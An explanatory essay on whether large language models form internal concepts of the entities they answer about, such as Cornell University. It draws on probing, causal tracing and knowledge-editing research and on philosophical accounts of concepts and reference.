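# Do language models have concepts of the entities they answer questions about? The evidence from probing and knowledge editing

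## How a language model answers a question about a university

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, which can answer questions about many particular things. For example, GPTKB's *Cornell University* entry holds 74 statements that researchers obtained by prompting OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Among them are the correct statements that Cornell is in Ithaca, New York, and that Ezra Cornell and Andrew Dickson White founded it in 1865.

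The source of such answers is harder to identify. The model might have an internal representation of Cornell that contributes to all of them, or the answers might come from associations between words, since "Cornell" and "Ithaca" often appear together in the training text. Researchers have investigated this by reading the numbers a model computes, changing those numbers, and training models under controlled conditions. Understanding these experiments requires a rough idea of how a model gets from a question to an answer.

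### From the prompt to the next token

Given the prompt "Cornell University is located in the city of", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction for researchers outside computer science, gives the usual size of that vocabulary as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most common words are a single token, but rare words and institutional names tend to be split into several, so a model usually has no single token for a university's name.

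Each token then gets a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. At the start this list is the same wherever the token occurs: "Cornell" begins with identical numbers in a sentence about the university and in one about Ezra Cornell. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

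$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector for the token at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution of attention, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution of a component called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations, which it computes afresh for every text. Its weights are the numbers that determine how one layer's activations turn into the next layer's. Training sets the weights, and they don't change while the model answers.

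Attention moves information between positions. At each position, the model computes a "query" vector and compares it with a "key" vector from that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more of the "value" vector from the key's position the model adds at the current position. In the Cornell prompt, this can carry information from "Cornell" to "University", and from both of them to the final "of". Information can't move backwards, so the vector at "Cornell" doesn't depend on the word "University". Researchers studying how a model processes a name therefore usually look at the name's last token, the first position where the whole name is available.

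The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by one matrix of weights to get a longer list of numbers, damps the weak ones, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes how this could work for the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". Attention brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The first matrix responds to the combination, and the second adds directions that stand for playing basketball and for the Chicago Bulls. Neither basketball nor Chicago appears in the prompt, so both must come from the weights. Beckmann presents this as an idealised case. Real models spread such associations over many overlapping directions, so a single number rarely represents a fact.

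After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In a successful run, "Ithaca" (or its first fragment) gets the highest probability. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

Geva and colleagues investigated which of these steps produce a factual answer in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. When they blocked the final position from drawing on the subject's name at particular layers, the probability of the right answer fell by as much as 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt had its effect at earlier layers and lowered the probability by 35% to 45%. They also translated the vector at the name's last token back into vocabulary words. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Across many subjects, close to half of the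 top 50 words in the upper layers also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In their interpretation, early MLP layers add related information to the vector at the end of the name, the rest of the prompt determines what kind of answer the final position needs, and attention then extracts the matching item.

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) presents roughly this picture as canonical, but it doesn't always hold. Choe, Cho and colleagues found in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) that in Qwen models, early attention layers contribute more to recall than MLP layers do. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg report in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) that a name typically has to pass through several layers before the answer is available. For about four facts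 in five, they found a second set of layers that could do the same job. The "Iron Man" list could equally come from a model with a concept of Iron Man or from one with many loose associations to the name.

### Entities, mentions and facts

An entity is a particular thing that people can name, such as one university, city or person. A mention is a stretch of text that names an entity. An attribute is a property of an entity, such as a university's city or founding year. Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Cornell University, located in, Ithaca).

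Mentions and entities don't correspond one to one, which causes many problems. GPTKB is a knowledge base (a database of such triples) built by prompting a language model for facts about one entity, then about the entities named in the answers, and so on. For example, its newest version, described in *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), has 128 different labels for the United States, while "Munich" can mean the city or the 2005 film.

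*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents the earlier version, which has two entries for Cornell. One is the entry with 74 statements, and the other, *Cornell University, Ithaca, New York*, has 67. Both give the right founders and year, but only the entry with the shorter name lists a campus in Doha and Richard Feynman on the faculty, and only the other lists map coordinates and a College of Human Ecology. These differences don't show that GPT-4.1 has two separate concepts of Cornell. The project collected facts under each name separately when it built this version, and two requests for a list of facts will seldom produce the same list, even when the model draws on the same knowledge for both.

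The opposite mistake, merging different entities, also happens. In the newer version of GPTKB, the entry for *Ithaca, New York, United States* lists the city as the setting of Homer's *Odyssey*. That version uses a language model to group mentions of the same entity. When Hu and colleagues checked 100 merges of identical labels, 98 were correct.

*LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing knowledge back to training text, counts a name as a mention of an entity only if it refers to the entity itself. "The Wahhabi school of Saudi Arabia" isn't a mention of Saudi Arabia, because the phrase refers to the school. "University of London" is a mention of that university, and by the same reasoning "Cornell University" mentions a university and not Ezra Cornell.

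### Knowledge in the weights and text in the prompt

A model can get "Ithaca" from its weights or from text in its prompt, which may be something the user typed or a web page that a search tool added. The weights reflect the training text, which ends at some date. Both of the older GPTKB entries name Martha Pollack as Cornell's president, as does LLMpedia's *Cornell University (Ithaca, New York)*, an article that GPT-5-mini wrote without looking anything up. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article *Cornell University* gives Michael Kotlikoff. With the newer article in its prompt, a model could copy the current name without any change to its weights.

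Beckmann tentatively compares the difference between a model's weights and its activations to the distinction philosophers draw between beliefs a person holds all the time and beliefs active at a given moment. The weights store the association between Jordan and basketball even when the model is processing a recipe, while the activations exist only during a run.

A model's activations differ depending on whether its answer comes from its weights or from the passage it was given. Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, took Wikipedia passages and checked whether a model could produce a given name without seeing the passage. They deleted the names it could produce, so that those answers had to come from the weights, and left the others in the passage for the model to copy. A simple classifier given only the model's activations then distinguished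 the two cases with a score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the wording of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording carried some information, but far too little to explain the result. Answering from the wrong source raised error rates by up to 70%.

Whether a model has a concept of Cornell depends on its weights, because a program could copy "Ithaca" out of a paragraph without knowing anything about Cornell.

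### Three accounts of a correct answer

According to the word-association account, a language model bases its answers on which words tend to occur together, and nothing inside it represents the entity. The account draws on a long-held view in linguistics that a word's meaning shows in the words that appear around it. The University of Virginia's *What Large Language Models Know* describes language models as built on a measurable version of that hypothesis. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes and rejects a cruder version, in which the model in effect tallies which words follow which. In both versions, the model completes the Cornell prompt with "Ithaca" because few other city names appear near "Cornell" so often.

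According to the separate-facts account, the model has stored the facts that Cornell is in Ithaca and that it was founded in 1865, but nothing connects them. The prompt triggers the fact about location, and the model outputs "Ithaca".

According to the entity-concept account, the model has one internal representation of Cornell. Different mentions of Cornell lead to this representation, and the model uses it to answer many different questions about the university. Beckmann and Queloz defend a similar view, arguing that models learn to connect varied descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge to one internal feature. This account, too, predicts that the model will answer "Ithaca".

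So the right answer is not evidence for any one of the three over the others. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows how simple a model can be and still produce it, by constructing a toy model with a single attention layer and no MLP layers. One part of the model responds to the relation and selects every attribute of the right type. Another responds to the subject and removes the attributes that aren't associated with it. For Cornell, that means selecting all cities and then removing those with no tie to the university. New York City might remain, since Cornell has well over a thousand academic staff there. The construction proves that such a model can exist, not that chatbots work this way.

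Longer answers also don't show whether a model has a concept of the university. In an example from *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023), LLaMA-2 13B continues "Fudan University is located in" with "Shanghai, China", then gives 1905 as the founding year and more than 40,000 as the number of students. A set of unconnected associations would produce the same text as a single store of facts about Fudan.

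Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. The network might use one internal mechanism for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, or it might have memorised each sentence with its answer. Its outputs can be identical in both cases, so Budding would tell them apart by changing something inside the network and seeing how many answers change. Her example concerns different wordings of one fact, but a concept of an entity would also have to serve different facts about that entity and meet other requirements.

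The accounts lead to different predictions for harder questions, such as those about Cornell College in Mount Vernon, Iowa, which has far less written about it than Cornell University. If the model answers from word associations, it should place the college in Ithaca too, because "Cornell" is associated with "Ithaca". If it stores separate facts, it should get some right and others wrong, such as the city right and the founding year wrong, depending on which facts the training text happened to repeat. If it has entity concepts, its errors should occur together. For example, a model that mistakes the college for the university would get the city, the year and the president all wrong. These predictions are only tendencies, and a name that splits into unusual tokens could cause mistakes on any account.

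Updating a fact should also have different effects depending on how the model stores it. Suppose developers alter the weights so that a model names Kotlikoff as Cornell's president. If the model stores that fact separately from related ones, it could still give an outdated answer when asked who succeeded Pollack. If it draws on one representation of Cornell, there is some reason to hope that related answers will change too. If the developers have only strengthened a link between words, the model may start naming Kotlikoff as the president of other universities.

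How a model produces its answers also affects when to believe them. Suppose someone has checked ten of its answers about Cornell and found them correct. If those ten and the eleventh all depend on the same representation, the ten are fairly good evidence that the eleventh is correct too. If the model stores each fact separately, they are evidence of little more than that the training text covered Cornell well. On the word-association account, the eleventh answer is only as reliable as the most common phrasing on the web. Beckmann and Queloz add that crude and sophisticated mechanisms can coexist in one model. The same model may well answer questions about Cornell University in one way and questions about Cornell College in another.

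## What having a concept of an entity would require

Philosophers do not agree on how to define a concept. They have proposed several conditions for having one, mostly with people or animals in mind. A language model could meet some of these conditions and fail others, so it matters which one an experiment tests. For example, a model might recognise Cornell under all its names and still store its location and founding year as unconnected facts.

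### Recognising the same entity again

The philosopher Ruth Millikan uses the term "same-tracking" for the ability to recognise a thing as the same thing on different occasions. To same-track Cornell University, a model would have to treat "Cornell", "Cornell University" and "the university that Ezra Cornell co-founded" as mentions of one entity. It would also have to distinguish that entity from Cornell College and from Ezra Cornell. A model that responded the same way to everything containing the word "Cornell" would manage the first task but fail the second.

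A model may treat different names as referring to the same entity when answering one question but not when answering another. If it learned Cornell's city and founding year from different texts, it might give the city when asked about the university by any of its names, but the year only when asked by its official name.

Beckmann and Queloz build on same-tracking in a longer argument that language models have something like conceptual understanding. They use the word "feature" for a direction in the space of a model's activations. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the model represents the entity or property in question. Their argument has six steps:

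1. Understanding something means grasping how its various aspects are connected.
2. A concept of an entity does this at the most basic level, by bringing the entity's different appearances under one representation.
3. Training rewards a model for forming such representations. Which words are likely to follow a description of Cornell depends on which university it describes, so a model that recognises the university predicts them better.
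4. Researchers have found features that respond to an entity under many descriptions and respond most strongly to that entity alone, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge.
5. Changing such a feature changes what the model writes, so the feature has a causal role.
6. A feature can be active when it shouldn't be, so a model can apply it wrongly, as a person can misapply a concept.

They conclude that these features do for a model roughly what concepts do for a person. They count recognising Cornell as conceptual understanding. Linking Cornell to Ithaca is knowledge of a fact, which they place at a further level called state-of-the-world understanding.

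The third step limits the argument because, as Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge, a model never learns a distinction that doesn't improve its predictions. Cornell College appears in much less text than Cornell University, so the argument gives less reason to expect a feature for the college. The fifth step is also weaker than the entity-concept account requires. Even if strengthening a feature makes a model write about Cornell, the model's answers about Cornell's city, founders and president may not all depend on that feature.

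### Lookup tables and latent variables

A sceptic can accept that models write fluently about universities and still deny that they have concepts of them. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that mimics intelligence by looking up every reply in an enormous table. If the table had an entry for every possible question about Cornell, the machine would answer them all correctly without anything inside it representing Cornell.

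Language models can't literally be such tables. Søgaard (2025) points out in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that they are generally too small to memorise all of their training text, and that they cope with text they have never seen. But a model could combine a smaller table with many shallow rules of thumb, which is why Beckmann and Queloz rely on evidence from inside the models.

A second objection is that this internal evidence may show only correlation. Any program that predicts text well without storing all of it has to compress it. To do so, it forms latent variables, which are internal quantities that don't appear in the text but help to predict it. Some of them will correlate with the things in the world that shaped the text, and one may well correlate with Cornell. It doesn't follow that this variable is about Cornell, just as the correlation between the width of a tree's rings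 and past rainfall doesn't show that the tree has a concept of rain.

Beckmann and Queloz reply that a representation must do more than correlate with something: it must also play a causal role and be capable of error. They say that features meet both conditions and tree rings meet neither. Each condition has its own literature.

### Being used, and being wrong

In 2023 the philosopher Harding proposed three criteria for saying that a language model represents something. The model's activations must carry information about that thing, the model must use the information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the thing. Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts the second criterion but rejects the third. Williams also requires a representation to play a causal role that helps explain the model's success.

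To have a concept of an entity, a model must use its information about that entity, because information can be present in a model without affecting its output. Researchers usually look for information with a probe, a small predictor trained to read a property from a model's activations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein explain how a probe can mislead, using Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes could read the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of only 1.7%. But a probe might have read only the list of moves from the activations, then computed the board from those moves using rules it learned in its own training. Likewise, a probe trained to predict where universities are could detect "Cornell" in the activations and output "Ithaca" from an association it learned in its own training.

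To rule this out, the researchers altered the activations that seemed to represent the colour of a disc. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, so the board information contributed to its moves. However, Goldstein and Levinstein mention later research suggesting that Othello-GPT gets from the board to its moves through thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones.

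Harding also ties representation to a task, so a model could represent Cornell for the task of giving locations but not for the task of naming presidents. *Representation in large language models* objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. The objection matters here because a concept of Cornell is supposed to serve many tasks. Experimenters still have to start with particular tasks, but they can then check whether the same activations matter for all of them.

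It is harder to tell when a model has misrepresented something. Suppose a model reads "Cornell College" and produces its usual pattern of activations for Cornell University. This is a mistake if the pattern represents the university, but not if it represents anything with "Cornell" in its name. Harding wants to include misrepresentation among the criteria for representation because it would explain a system's failures, just as representation explains its successes. Yetman replies that neither explains anything by itself, so a test for representation doesn't need to include misrepresentation.

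One way to decide what a pattern stands for is to ask what its function is. A heart's function is to pump blood because hearts that did so helped animals survive, so a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning. Mollo and Millière argue that training gives a model's internal states functions in a similar way, since it keeps whatever improves performance. Goldstein and Levinstein agree, and they don't think it matters that mutations are random while training adjusts the weights toward better predictions.

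Training rewards a model for predicting the right next token. It would reward a pattern that tracks Cornell as much as one that tracks a certain kind of text about Cornell whenever the two coincide, as they nearly always do in the training text. Goldstein and Levinstein answer a related objection by saying that a model could represent the world as a means of predicting text. That seems plausible, but it doesn't establish whether a particular pattern's function is to track Cornell or that kind of text.

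### One cause behind many answers

Budding uses another condition, which comes from the philosopher Martin Davies. Davies described tacit knowledge as a middle ground between knowing a rule explicitly and merely conforming to it. A traditional expert system has explicit knowledge, because a programmer can open its database and read the rule. A neural network that sorts cats from dogs merely conforms to a rule, and often to several at once. Its answers might fit "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat" equally well. With tacit knowledge, nobody can simply read the rule off the network, but something in the network corresponds to the rule and causes the answers.

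Davies set three constraints on tacit knowledge. Budding illustrates them with her imagined network for tourist attractions, whose only outputs are "Paris" and "Berlin":

- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs stand for something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
- Causal systematicity: when several inputs and outputs form a meaningful pattern, one mechanism is responsible for all of them. Every sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is should depend on one "causal common factor", and every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate on another.
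- Syntactic structure: inputs that belong together share a physical property that sends them to the same mechanism. For example, one unit might be active whenever a sentence mentions the Eiffel Tower.

Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations would fail the third constraint. Such a network represents a word as a pattern of activity over many units, and the pattern changes with context. "Drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" both contain "coffee", but the network may have no pattern common to both. Without a shared property, nothing ensures that both inputs engage the same mechanism, so causal systematicity fails as well.

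Budding replies that the constraint is too strict. She argues that similar inputs don't need to share an identical property if the model places them close together in its vector space and so processes them in similar ways. She attributes this placement to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. Her evidence of causal systematicity comes from experiments with ROME, a method for rewriting a fact in a model's weights. The edits mostly carried over to other wordings and mostly left other facts unchanged. She calls this evidence preliminary and warns that the common factors may overlap or extend over several layers. She concludes that some language models probably have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

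Her reply to Davies needs some correction. Mentions that contain the token "Cornell" do share an identical property at the embedding layer, that token's starting vector. But this property doesn't distinguish the university, because "Cornell College" has it too and "the Ivy League university in Ithaca" doesn't. If mentions of the university share a property that other mentions lack, the model must compute it in later layers. Similar vectors wouldn't be sufficient there either, because two universities with similar names and descriptions could have very similar vectors, and the model would still have to send them to different mechanisms.

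Tacit knowledge of a fact also isn't enough for a concept of an entity. The toy network can't illustrate the difference because it answers only one question about each landmark. Suppose a model uses one mechanism to answer every wording of "Where is Cornell?" and another to answer every wording of "When did Cornell open?" Then the model has tacit knowledge of two facts, as the separate-facts account proposes. For the entity-concept account to be right, the answers to both questions must also have a common cause. Later steps can differ, since the model has to select a city for one question and a year for the other.

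### Recombining what one knows

Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for any property *G* that they have a conception of. He called this condition the generality constraint. For example, someone who can think that Cornell is in Ithaca, and who knows what it is for a university to move, can also think that Cornell has moved to Chicago.

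A language model can produce almost any string of words, so writing "Cornell has moved to Chicago" shows very little about whether it has a concept of Cornell. A better test is whether the model infers what would follow, such as that the campus would then be in Illinois and students would no longer live near Cayuga Lake.

Definitions of knowledge raise the same issue. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, observe that researchers often credit a model with a fact if it completes a single sentence correctly. But a model might answer "Berlin" to one question about Germany's capital and "Hamburg" to another wording of it. One of the stricter definitions that they formalise requires what they call belief⁺. A model $M$ believes⁺ a statement $p$ if

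- $M$ believes $p$, meaning that it is much more confident in $p$ than in the alternatives,
- $M$ believes every $q$ that follows from $p$, and
- $M$ believes no $q$ that implies $\neg p$ (that $p$ is false).

No person meets the second condition, because nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. Fierro and colleagues base a milder definition on J. L. Austin's work. It requires believing only the relevant consequences, and only with some probability. Under this more reasonable standard, a model that names Michael Kotlikoff as Cornell's president should also treat Martha Pollack as a former president, but it needn't work out what follows for the university's letterhead.

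A model with a concept of an entity should be able to combine facts about it from different sources. If one text places Cornell in Ithaca and another lists Ezra Cornell as a founder, the model should be able to name the city where the university he co-founded is located, even if no training text connects the two facts. Models sometimes fail at even simpler tasks. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the "reversal curse", in which a model gets "A is B" right but fails on "B is A".

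### Whether "Cornell" refers to Cornell

Even if a model met all of these conditions, it would remain an open philosophical question whether its word "Cornell" refers to the university in New York State. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that it may do so quite easily. They start with a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, the false claim that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete (Gödel did). When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. By contrast, if ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their pattern wouldn't refer to anyone.

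On this view, Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. The idea comes mainly from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, and Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies it to AI systems. According to Cappelen and Dever, a symbol's role in the network's calculations doesn't determine what it refers to. The words in a model's training text also have a history, since people wrote "Cornell" to talk about Cornell.

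Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer, since they leave open whether a model belongs to the community of speakers and has the minimal intention to use words as that community does. Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives more weight to these doubts. Putnam thought speakers must intend to refer to the same kind of thing as other speakers do, so an inherited causal link to human language might not be enough.

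Even if the word does refer, referring in this way requires much less than having a concept. Luke's word refers to Peano, but Luke can't tell Peano from Gödel. Evans accepted that people can use a name this way after picking it up from others, but he held that to think about a thing, a person must know which thing it is. By that standard, a model could refer to Cornell the first time it used the name correctly and still have no concept of Cornell.

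Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, argues that text alone can never settle what words mean. In Nissani's model, a community has a set of concepts $K$, a vocabulary $W$ and a mapping $L: K \rightarrow W$ that gives each concept its word. The community's habits of speech determine the probability of each word $w_i$ after each context $c_j$:

$$P_{ij} = \Pr(w_i \mid c_j)$$

Developers give a language model the vocabulary $W$, and the model learns $P_{ij}$ in training, but it never learns $K$ or $L$. Suppose a second community lives in a different world and shares no concepts with the first, but has the same vocabulary and nearly the same probabilities. In that world, "Cornell" might name a kind of weather. Training on either community's text would produce the same model, so nothing in the model could determine whether "Cornell" means a university or a kind of weather.

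The argument has two weaknesses. The existence of our word statistics doesn't show that the same statistics could arise in a world with entirely different concepts, so Nissani's principle that whatever exists is possible doesn't establish that the second community is possible. It's hard to see how talk about weather could match, word for word, everything people write about Cornell's founders, tuition fees and ice hockey team. And even if the second community is possible, Mandelkern and Linzen can say that the history of the text fixes the reference. The model's words could then refer even though it couldn't work out from statistics which world its text came from, just as Luke's word refers to a particular mathematician though he can't work out which one.

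Søgaard sorts the published views into five positions. He distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns how words relate to each other, from referential semantics, which concerns how words relate to the world.

| Position | Inferential semantics? | Referential semantics? | What would connect "Cornell" to the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Nothing |
| 2 | Yes | No | Nothing |
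| 3 | Yes | Yes | The model's internal representations have a structure similar to that of the world |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | The model's text comes from people who used the name for the university |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots | People gave the chatbot feedback during training |

Søgaard defends a sixth position that combines the third and fourth. He thinks internal structure more naturally fixes the meaning of colour words, while chains of communication more naturally fix the reference of proper names. If he's right, the reference of "Cornell" depends mostly on things outside the model.

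Søgaard's objection to the fifth position shows why experiments on a model's internals can't settle the whole dispute. He imagines a model that already handles conversation so well that training on human feedback leaves every weight unchanged. The model before this training and the chatbot after it are identical, but according to the fifth position, only the chatbot's words refer. Søgaard finds that absurd. A defender could answer that history also distinguishes Luke's sentence from the ants' identical pattern. Whoever is right, any experiment on the two models' activations or weights would give the same result for both.

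Experiments can show what a pattern of activations responds to and what it causes, but not which theory of reference or function is correct. So they also can't settle whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, or whether training is the right kind of history to give an internal state a function. They do bear on the difference between the second and third positions, because researchers can measure how closely a model's internal structure matches the structure of the world.

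### Miami, Trinity and Ryerson

Some real universities make the internal requirements harder to meet. Miami University, founded in 1809, is in Oxford, Ohio, while the University of Miami opened more than a century later in Florida. Because "Miami" is associated with Florida, a model that relied on word associations would tend to put both universities there. Answering "Ohio" for Miami University is therefore better evidence of same-tracking than answering "Ithaca" for Cornell. But the mix-up is so well known that a model could have memorised the location. A stronger test would also ask for the founding year and the nearest large city, and check whether the answers share an internal cause.

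"Trinity College" poses a different problem because the name alone doesn't identify an entity. There are Trinity Colleges in Dublin, Cambridge and Hartford, Connecticut, among other places. A model that answers "Dublin" without further context has guessed which college the user meant, rather than confused one with another. The same-tracking requirement therefore has to apply to a mention in its context. "Trinity College, which owns the Book of Kells" should lead to the Dublin college, and "Trinity College, where Newton studied" to the Cambridge one. This also makes Davies's third constraint more demanding, since the same two words must lead to different mechanisms depending on the rest of the sentence.

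A model that has a concept of an entity should be able to use what it learned about that entity under one name when a question uses another. For example, Ryerson University in Toronto, founded in 1948, became Toronto Metropolitan University in 2022. A model trained on later text should give 1948 as the founding year for either name. If it doesn't connect the names, it might give 2022 for the new one, or confuse the institution with the much older University of Toronto. Reciting that Ryerson changed its name isn't sufficient, because a model could store that sentence as one more separate fact. A model whose training text ended before the change can't connect the names, but this wouldn't be evidence about whether it had a concept of Ryerson.

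### Requirements that experiments can test

Leaving aside reference and the disputed theories of function, five requirements remain that researchers can test on a model:

1. Information present: a probe can read the entity's attributes, such as a university's city, from the model's activations, and the probe isn't supplying the answers itself.
2. Identity across names: different mentions of one entity lead to the same internal representation, and mentions of other entities with similar names don't.
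3. Causal use: changing that representation changes the model's answers to many different questions about the entity, and leaves its answers about other entities alone.
4. Consequences of a change: when the model acquires a new fact about the entity, its answers to questions that depend on that fact change too.
5. Joining of separately learned facts: the model can combine facts about the entity that it learned from different texts or under different names.

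## What training statistics can answer without a concept

A model can answer many questions about universities without meeting any of these five requirements. The University of Bologna is in Bologna, so a model that repeats the last word of the name gets the city right, even if its training text never mentioned the university. This also works for the universities of Vienna, Oslo and Toronto. It fails for Miami University, which is in Ohio, and the University of Warwick, which is in Coventry, but the model would still get many answers right on a long list of universities.

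### Cues in the name

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, found that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, used tricks of this kind. BERT correctly gave "French" as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The second answer is a reason to doubt that the first came from knowledge of Marais.

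To measure the effect, they filtered LAMA, then a standard test in which a model fills in the missing word of a factual sentence. They first deleted every question whose answer appears in the entity's name, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. That removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. Then they asked BERT to complete sentences such as "Jean is a common name in the following language". They also deleted a question if its correct answer was among BERT's top three guesses for either of the person's names. This second filter removed 58% of the questions about native languages.

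The average score of the smaller version of BERT fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both. So BERT did much better on questions whose answers it could have guessed from the name, though it may also have known some of those answers.

Poerner and colleagues then replaced each name with a single vector for the entity, so BERT could not use the name. Applying the filters now lowered the score only from 29.1% to 28.2%. But a program had learned those vectors from the words and links around each entity in Wikipedia, much as static word embeddings, a baseline for probes, are learned from the words around each word. Removing name cues therefore rules out one shortcut, but other word associations could still explain the score.

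The first filter would delete the question of which city the University of Bologna is in, but keep the same question about Miami University. It would miss subtler cues, such as "Universidad", which suggests a Spanish-speaking country. Founding years are a better test than cities because they are harder to guess from a name.

### Four routes to an answer

A correct answer that survives such filters may still be a lucky guess. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, distinguish four ways in which a model can arrive at its next word, and they collected examples of each for three older models, GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2. They applied three checks:

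1. Is the model stating a fact at all? If it is continuing a story, they call the result generic text completion.
2. Is the answer stable? They required it to be among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the question. A city that comes up for only one wording of "Where was she born?" is a guess.
3. Does the answer rest on a surface cue? The cue can be a word shared by the question and the answer, a person's name, or the wording of the question. For example, "was born in" may bring up London whoever the sentence is about. A stable answer that rests on such a cue is a shallow heuristic. If it has no such cue, is correct and concerns a well-known subject, they count it as exact recall.

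The heuristic examples used invented people, because a model can't have memorised anything about someone who doesn't exist. The experiment then blocked the final position in the prompt from drawing on the subject's name, as Geva and colleagues had done, and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. The figures here are for GPT-2 XL.

| Route | Where the examples came from | Number of examples | Fall in probability without the name |
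|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text completion | Wikipedia sentences | 1,000 | 7% |
| Guess | Real subjects, unstable answers | 3,282 | 40% |
| Shallow heuristic | Invented people, stable answers | 8,352 | Little or none |
| Exact recall | Real subjects, stable and correct answers | 1,322 | 80% |

The number of examples doesn't show how often a model answers in each way, because Saynova and colleagues chose strict thresholds to get clean cases. The 1,322 examples of exact recall cover only 191 different facts.

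Much of what people believe about where models store facts comes from research on 1,209 facts from the CounterFact dataset that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Saynova and colleagues' results cast doubt on this research. They judged that 510 of the model's answers probably rest on heuristics, and found that 365 of the facts were probably too obscure for the model to have memorised.

They repeated causal tracing, the method behind those beliefs. Researchers corrupt the name in a prompt, then restore single activations to see which ones bring the answer back. For exact recall, restoring MLP layers in the middle of the model had the largest effect, at the last token of the name. None of the other three routes produced this peak. But when they mixed recall, heuristics and guesses in equal parts, the average showed the peak again, although two thirds of the examples didn't have it. An average over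 correct answers can therefore make a model appear to look up facts that it mostly guesses.

The four routes also differ inside a model. A small neural network given only the causal-tracing results identified the route correctly in 72% to 78% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

Applying this method to universities would take more work because its name filter covers only people. Saynova and colleagues noticed signs of name-based heuristics for other subjects but had no way to filter them out. Even exact recall without such heuristics would fit the separate-facts account.

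### How often the text gives the fact

When an entity's name gives no clue to the answer, a model's answer depends a lot on how often the fact appeared in its training text. Kandpal and colleagues and Mallen and colleagues both reported in 2023 that models are less likely to recall facts that are rare in that text. For their PopQA test, Mallen and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a substitute for counts in the training text. According to Saynova and colleagues, Mallen and colleagues found a strong correlation between a subject's popularity and whether a model had memorised facts about it.

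A newer study, *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2026), avoids name cues almost entirely by asking models for the code numbers of entries in scientific catalogues. In the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do, "kidney development" is GO:0001822 and "kidney morphogenesis" is GO:0060993. Nobody could work out either number from the label, so a model that gives the right one must have memorised it. GPT-4, the best of the four models tested, gave the right code for 13% of the Gene Ontology and 37% of the disease entries taken from ICD-10.

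They then used Google to count the web pages where each label and its code appear together, and sorted the entries into 50 groups from rarest to most common. The rank correlation between a group's frequency and a model's accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.99, where 1 would mean that accuracy rises with every step up in frequency. Averaging within groups hides the variation between single entries, so frequency predicts any one answer less well than it predicts a group's accuracy. All four models are old, and current ones surely know more of the codes.

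When GPT-4 gave a wrong Gene Ontology code, the code often belonged to an entry with a similar label, an error like giving Cornell College the founding year of Cornell University. The two labels shared about a third of their words on average, compared with 15% for the weakest model. Gene Ontology labels are formulaic, so some of this overlap would arise by chance.

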